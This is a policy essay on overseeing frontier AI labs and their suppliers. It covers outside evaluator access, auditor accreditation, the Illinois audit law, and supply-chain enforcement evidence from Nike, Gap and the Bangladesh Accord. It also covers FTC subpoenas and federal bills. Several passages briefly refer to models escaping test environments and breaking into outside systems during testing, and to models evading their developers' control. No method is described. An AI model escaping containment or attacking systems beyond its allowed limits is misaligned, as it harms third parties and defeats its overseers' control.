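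The labs and their evaluators argued over publication in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei promised evaluators permanent access and said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. Yet as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

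The labs feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to bar an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would make labs harder to compare and could leave the evaluator dependent on one lab.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that these categories were fixed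 in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These are good terms because readers will at least know when METR thinks a redaction matters.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish. It is in the lowest of three tiers, and Anthropic will consider moving it up after the review.

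Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. One of them, METR, takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations and public grants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Another, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort on safeguards. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent, but Faculty does not seem to meet that condition.

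A lab can also refuse an evaluator access. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Permanent access for one evaluator is valuable, but it lasts only as long as the lab allows it. OpenAI had not presented a comparable plan by mid-October.

### Who audits the auditors

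The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, but nobody has settled what a competent AI auditor must know or do. Manheim and colleagues argue that writing fixed audit standards now would be harmful, because the standards would multiply, conflict and soon be out of date. They want a permanent board to keep updating audit methods, as one does in accounting. The board would include people harmed by AI systems as well as those who profit from them.

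Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. It would be more independent than the planned Standards Authority, where three labs would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

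Some of the proposal's contributors also have an interest in it, since they work for testing organisations or an AI insurer that might gain business from compulsory audits. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. AVERI does not intend to sell audits itself, but the insurer is one of its funders, according to Fortune (2026).

The Appia Foundation, an industry body, is trying to give auditors common criteria. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on June 17 with 13 member companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Arm, Mastercard and Siemens. It plans to publish one set of specifications with requirements and guidance, and another to help assessors test whether those requirements are met.

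Under Appia's plan, each company would be assessed only on what is relevant to its role, and the firms that buy from it would receive its evidence. For example, a lab could show once that it had tested a model for prompt injection, and 5,000 application builders could reuse the result instead of each sending the lab a questionnaire. However, any mistake in the lab's assessment would also spread to all 5,000 builders.

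### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier labs. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each such company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

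Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company can require the auditor to read those versions on site and can restrict note-taking. The report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, the methods used and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Failing to have an audit can cost the company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

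These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest but keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited company picks and pays its auditor. The Act doesn't require random assignment, rotation or repeat checks. An auditor that owns no shares in the lab, and whose fee doesn't depend on this year's findings, may still want to please the lab so that it is hired again next year.

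The Act requires the company to write a safety framework and follow it, so the criteria are also partly the lab's own, as they are under the White House Accord. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Those firms may have the staff, but they would still lack national standards. Legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028, which leaves some time to write them.

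### Beyond the lab

Almost none of this applies directly to suppliers or deployers. The Illinois Act places its duty on the lab and mentions contractors only when it requires the auditor to assess the lab's internal controls. An auditor could use that requirement to ask how the lab supervises its testing firms, but the Act gives the auditor no right to enter those firms' offices. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the law will change vendor contracts and procurement checks anyway. METR's staff at Anthropic can see what Anthropic knows about its suppliers, but without customer data they can learn little about how deployers use Claude.

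Any firm in the chain can seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Appia's specifications are meant to be available to the same firms, but both are voluntary. Thomas and colleagues reviewed impact assessments, audits, sustainable investing and certification in neighbouring industries, and concluded that, for the upstream harms of AI, most of these methods are immature or poorly applied. Nobody appears to have published a random audit of any frontier lab's suppliers.

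Such an audit would not be very expensive. Four labs could give an initiative the full list of suppliers that handle their models, weights or data. The initiative would draw 59 names, assign auditors by lot, pay them from membership fees and have a second team recheck 12 of the firms. At an assumed $25,000 per visit, the 71 visits would cost about $1.8 million, or less than $450,000 per lab. The supply contracts would need to allow unannounced visits. Suppliers would be more likely to cooperate if the initiative helped them correct a first failure.

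Deployers are harder to audit because their records are often confidential. But an auditor can check a program that drafts hospital letters by running it on invented patient files, without reading any real ones.

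## Responding to a failure: dialogue, help and penalties

Suppose an audit finds that a testing firm has left its test machines connected to the internet. The lab that hired the firm should stop the tests the same day, whoever was at fault. It can then help the firm fix the problem, threaten to end the contract, or end it. An initiative has a similar choice when a member breaks a norm, although expulsion is often the only penalty it can impose. Nobody appears to have measured which response works best in AI, but researchers have studied the question in clothing and electronics factories for about 20 years.

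### For and against talking first

Partners often break a rule because they don't know how to follow it. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) reviews research that attributes many violations to ignorance, incompetence or inattention. A buyer may be able to help because it has seen the same problem in other factories. But a supplier that fears losing its orders is less likely to disclose its difficulties, and may hide its overtime from inspectors instead of asking how to reduce it.

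The buyer may also have caused the violation. Nike found that its own purchasing practices had led suppliers to break its overtime limits. Irregular, the testing firm behind the open connections of 2026, says it worked to very short deadlines. A conversation might persuade the lab to extend the deadline for a supplier in this position, whereas threatening the supplier does not give it more time.

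Soundararajan, Brown and Wicks (2019), in *Can multi-stakeholder initiatives improve global supply chains?*, apply this thinking to whole initiatives. They argue that initiatives are nominally voluntary but have mostly relied on coercion, which causes friction among participants and encourages decoupling. They also say that collaboration has often failed where participants had little room to deliberate. They propose changing both the attitudes of buyers, suppliers and other participants and the way they make decisions together, so that they cooperate willingly. In AI, testing firms might help to write the isolation rule, and the labs might have to answer their complaints about deadlines before adopting it. The proposal is theoretical and doesn't show that suppliers treated this way comply more.

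The main argument against dialogue is that talks can go on for years while the violation continues, and that the company can cite them whenever a journalist asks about the violation. Talks among members can also leave out critics. *Dissent in Consensusland* (2019) argues that initiatives can't be democratic by themselves, and that researchers should also look at the opponents outside them.

Some firms know how to comply and decide not to. Suppose an isolated network costs a testing firm *C* = $40,000 a year, and its contract with a lab brings in *V* = $500,000 of profit. If *q* is the chance that going without the network will cost the firm its contract, a firm that cares only about money will buy the network when

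*q* × *V* > *C*

Here, *q* has to be above 8%. If the lab only offers advice, *q* is close to zero. The lab can raise *q* by inspecting more often and acting on what it finds, raise *V* with a longer contract, or lower *C* by paying for part of the network, so help and threats can reinforce each other.

### Help at Nike

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Conditions appeared to improve significantly when suppliers also got help with scheduling their work and improving their quality and efficiency. A companion study, *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006), compared two similar Mexican factories that supplied Nike and linked the differences in their working conditions to how each organised its work, though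 two factories are too few to establish that explanation.

A later Nike programme allowed a stronger test. Supplier factories paid tuition for their managers to spend eight weeks at a training centre in Sri Lanka learning lean manufacturing, a system developed at Toyota that reduces stocks of half-finished goods and makes workers responsible for spotting defects. The programme did not teach labour standards.

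Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries between 2009 and 2013. They compared changes in audit grades at factories that adopted lean manufacturing with changes at other factories over the same period. Without lean manufacturing, factories had failing labour grades about 41% of the time, and adopting it reduced the chance of a failing grade by 15 percentage points. The difference took about 18 months to become statistically clear.

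The labour grades mainly reflect pay and working hours, and the researchers found no clear effect on health and safety. This suggests that training workers to find defects gave managers a reason to pay them properly, because the factory would lose more if they left. If better management had simply made every rule easier to follow, health and safety should have improved as well.

When choosing factories for the programme, Nike favoured large, long-standing suppliers whose managers seemed committed, so the programme might do less for a reluctant supplier. But every factory that Nike invited accepted, and the adopters' grades had not clearly been improving faster than other factories' grades before they adopted the system. The programme had no effect on labour grades in China, where almost half of the audited factories were.

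The evidence from electronics is less encouraging. In *Production Goes Global, Compliance Stays Local* (2015), Distelhorst, Locke and two colleagues studied Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in seven countries. A factory's country predicted its compliance, but repeated audits, training and the buyer's power did not. Factories complied more where government inspectors and local civil society were strong. This suggests that a lab's help may achieve less in a country where nobody else checks the supplier.

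### Threats at Gap

Gap changed its policy partway through a ten-year series of factory audits, so its audits allow a comparison of help alone with help plus a threat. Until 2016, a factory that failed its yearly audit got extra attention from Gap's compliance staff but rarely lost orders. From mid-2016, the managers who place Gap's orders also told failing factories to pass the next audit or risk losing Gap's business. Gap continued to help failing factories and typically gave them at least one more chance.

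The current version of the study is *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Distelhorst and Amengual, 2025). A 2020 working paper by the same researchers explains the method. A formula scored each factory on violations in more than 700 categories, and factories that scored below a fixed line failed. Factories just below the line are very similar to those just above it, except that they failed, so any difference between the two groups at the next audit is probably due to the failing grade and what Gap did about it. The data covered 1,366 factories in 33 countries.

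Under the old policy, from 2010 to 2014, failing an audit had no measurable effect on a factory's next score (an estimated change of −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 1.6). After Gap introduced the threat, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points (2.8 to 20.4) and the chance of passing by 22 percentage points. Gap's own staff did most of these audits and might have gone easier on factories they had helped. However, there was also an improvement in audits done by Better Work, an independent programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group, although that estimate used only 38 factories near the pass mark.

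Nearly all the improvement came from factories that had supplied Gap for at least six years. Their scores rose by about 26 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points for newer suppliers. Suppliers that faced more competition also responded more strongly, a result added in the 2025 version. Both results fit the inequality above, because a long relationship is worth more to a supplier, and a supplier with many competitors is easier to replace.

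These results do not show that help is useless. Under the old policy, factories that passed also got a plan for correcting their violations, so the study compared more help with less help rather than none. Gap never made threats without offering help, so nobody knows whether threats alone would have worked. Gap also often buys more than a third of a supplier's output, so the same threat from a small customer would probably have less effect.

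Nike's results may have differed from Gap's because the two companies gave different kinds of help. Nike's training changed how a factory made money, which gave its managers their own reasons to treat workers better. Gap's staff mostly advised factories on correcting particular violations, which may only have added to the factories' costs. Nike also kept auditing its suppliers, so its training supplemented ordinary pressure rather than replacing it.

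Failing factories improved after Gap introduced the threat, but they did not become fully compliant. Average violations per audit fell from 21.6 to 16.3, although the most serious kind fell from 0.8 to 0.2. Buyers could also reward improvement, but they may rarely do so. One clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation on labour conditions did not increase its orders when a factory's standards improved.

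### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In the Gap study, the buyer could punish the supplier, but the supplier's workers could not punish the buyer. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh gave unions the power to punish buyers. Clothing companies and unions signed it in 2013, after the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building killed more than 1,100 people. More than 200 companies eventually joined. They agreed to have their suppliers' factories independently inspected, to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs, and to negotiate terms that let factories afford the repairs. Companies and unions had equal numbers of seats on the governing committee, and a union could take a company to binding arbitration.

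Unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands for failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Supplier codes like those AI labs publish give nobody a comparable right against the lab.

Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that did not make repairs, but unions did not sign its agreement and could not enforce it. By the end of 2018, both bodies reported that factories had completed roughly 90% of the repairs inspectors had called for.

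This comparison can't show whether the Accord's binding terms made a difference. Companies chose which body to join, many factories supplied members of both, and each body reported its own progress. The Alliance might also have done less without a stricter rival. The terms clearly mattered when a brand failed to meet its obligations, because they let the unions obtain money for repairs.

The best experimental evidence comes from the Alliance. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with its 29 member companies and 84 factories, and randomly chose where the companies would enforce a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees. Enforcement increased compliance and improved measures of safety. Amengual and Distelhorst call this strong evidence for such committees. The experiment also shows that a group of buyers can improve compliance with at least one duty without a binding agreement with unions.

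Few industries have copied the Accord. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative to ordinary buyer-run programmes has spread very far, including enforceable agreements with brands. An AI version of the Accord would need a party outside the labs with the right to bring a case, such as a union of data workers or an organisation whose systems a model had attacked. The agreement could also require the labs to pay for safeguards. In the twentieth century, American garment unions won agreements that similarly required lead firms to pay their contractors a fair price and take on some labour costs directly.

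### What AI firms do when a partner fails

AI companies already share some information about failures, and this helped when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records. But nobody appears to have measured whether such sharing generally helps companies find failures earlier or have fewer accidents.

In the United States, pilots can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA. This protection is meant to encourage honest reports and does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI initiative could similarly promise that a testing firm will keep its contract if it reports an escape within 24 hours, and will lose it if it conceals one.

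Labs and their partners also repair flaws together. When Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations, it combined advice with pressure, since testers may lose income during a pause. It put similar pressure on its software vendors after the Cathedral break-in. Both responses seem sensible, but no one has published a comparison of escapes or break-ins before and after them.

Labs' work with deployers is even harder to judge, because no lab appears to have published how many customers it warns or helps, or how many break the rules again.

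A lab could test how well help and threats work by randomly dividing application builders that failed a prompt injection test into four groups. The groups would get help, a threat of losing access, both, or only the test result. Gap never ran such an experiment, but 64% of failing factories passed their next audit before it introduced a similar threat, and 85% did afterwards. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that large would require about 67 builders per group, or fewer than 300 in total, and the leading labs have thousands.

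Until somebody runs such an experiment, Gap's policy is a reasonable starting point for partners that a lab can credibly leave. The lab could give a failing tester 30 days and some technical help, then make an unannounced second check and end the contract if the tester fails again. But a calculating firm might spend nothing on compliance until its first failure. Because a break-in at a hospital may do lasting harm, while a late wage payment can be corrected afterwards, the first failure should also carry a penalty, such as losing the fee for the faulty tests.

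The threat to drop a supplier would be weak against a cloud company such as Amazon, and perhaps also against a specialist tester with few rivals. If several labs agreed to drop the tester, they would have more power over it but might break competition law. In *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, Huijts suggests that EU law may allow carefully structured talks on common safety standards if they do not keep other companies out of the market. An independent body's decision to withdraw the tester's certificate on published grounds would probably be easier to defend than a joint boycott, but each lab should still decide for itself whom to hire.

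### How consumer law can enforce a promise

A lab's promise can be enforceable even if nobody meant it to be a contract, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Suppose a lab's website says that outside experts test every model in an isolated environment, and customers choose its product partly for that reason. If the lab knows that its testers often fail to isolate the environment, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the statement as deceptive. The agency must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and mattered to their decisions. A precise promise is therefore easier to enforce than a statement that the company "takes safety seriously".

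The FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial harm, even if the company made no promises. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, the agency has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they ask for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency could use the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not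 publicly established that either company broke the law.

The inquiry could extend to suppliers, since the FTC also plans to send demands to third parties, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A testing firm might then have to hand over the contract, which would show who promised to close the connection. In September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that leads to a hack. In the cases at Irregular, this would put at least as much responsibility on the labs as on the firm that built the environment.

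States can also use their own consumer laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, the day before the subpoenas became public, though according to The News International their case concerns young users' safety and mental health.

### Laws that require a published promise

California and New York have gone further by requiring large labs to publish a safety framework and fining them if they don't follow it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws are similar because in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. But New York gives labs 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

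Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use a wider range of powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Possible penalty | Does it reach a lab's suppliers and customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer protection law (FTC) | Most companies that do business in the United States | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order | Yes, for their own claims and conduct, but not for the lab's promises |
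| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if they train frontier models themselves |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Only if they train frontier models themselves |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers that put such models on the EU market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and limits on the model | Not suppliers, but a firm that changes a model substantially can count as a developer |

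The California and New York laws can still affect suppliers through the lab's framework. If the framework says the lab checks every outside tester's network before the first test, the lab can be fined for skipping the check. The lab has made no such commitment if its framework doesn't mention testers, so an initiative could require its members to include their duties towards suppliers in the frameworks they publish. State officials could then enforce those duties against the labs.

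The incidents of 2026 may fall outside much of this law. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in apparently caused neither. Huijts finds a similar gap in the EU, where the AI Act generally does not cover models used only for internal research, or testing done before a model goes on the market. A contract or an initiative's own rules would have to cover these cases.

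### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The government nonetheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much they would leave to the companies:

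- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers.
- The MONITOR Act also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve.

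The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An organisation whose systems a model broke into could then seek compensation without a contract with the developer. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately.

These bills place the main duties on the companies that train frontier models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have covered firms that only use other companies' AI tools, but with the lightest requirements (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). For example, a hospital that uses a lab's model to draft letters would face far fewer duties than the lab.

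Anthropic has proposed its own bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. None of the known break-ins during testing would obviously have met these thresholds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

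Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto bills and has resisted calls to slow AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts some support for legislation from both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. A convener therefore cannot count on a federal regulator to enforce its norms in 2027.

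### Do penalties make firms promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to weaken it. Its lawyers may replace "we will stop training" with "we will consider whether to stop training", which is almost impossible to breach. SB 53 allows such changes, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

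Companies evidently weaken their safety promises even without a legal penalty, and the timing of the best-known changes doesn't show that penalties caused them. xAI dropped specific thresholds for dangerous abilities in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons.

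Repeating the 2025 scoring of companies' safety frameworks would test this more carefully. If frameworks had become vaguer at companies covered by SB 53 than at companies outside it, that would be some evidence that the law discourages promises, though weak evidence because there are so few companies.

The size of the penalty probably matters too. A $1 million fine is about 0.003% of the revenue of a lab that earns $30 billion a year, so it gives the lab little reason to obey its framework or to rewrite it. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $900 million for the same lab. But the lab couldn't escape many of the EU duties by promising less, because they apply whatever its framework says.

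Gap's suppliers could not avoid a serious penalty by weakening the rule, because Gap had written it. They could only comply, hide their violations or lose the business. An initiative can limit labs in the same way by setting a minimum text that every member must include in its framework. Members could add to this text but not delete from it. A lab could still leave the initiative, but it would then have to explain its departure to customers who had relied on its promise.
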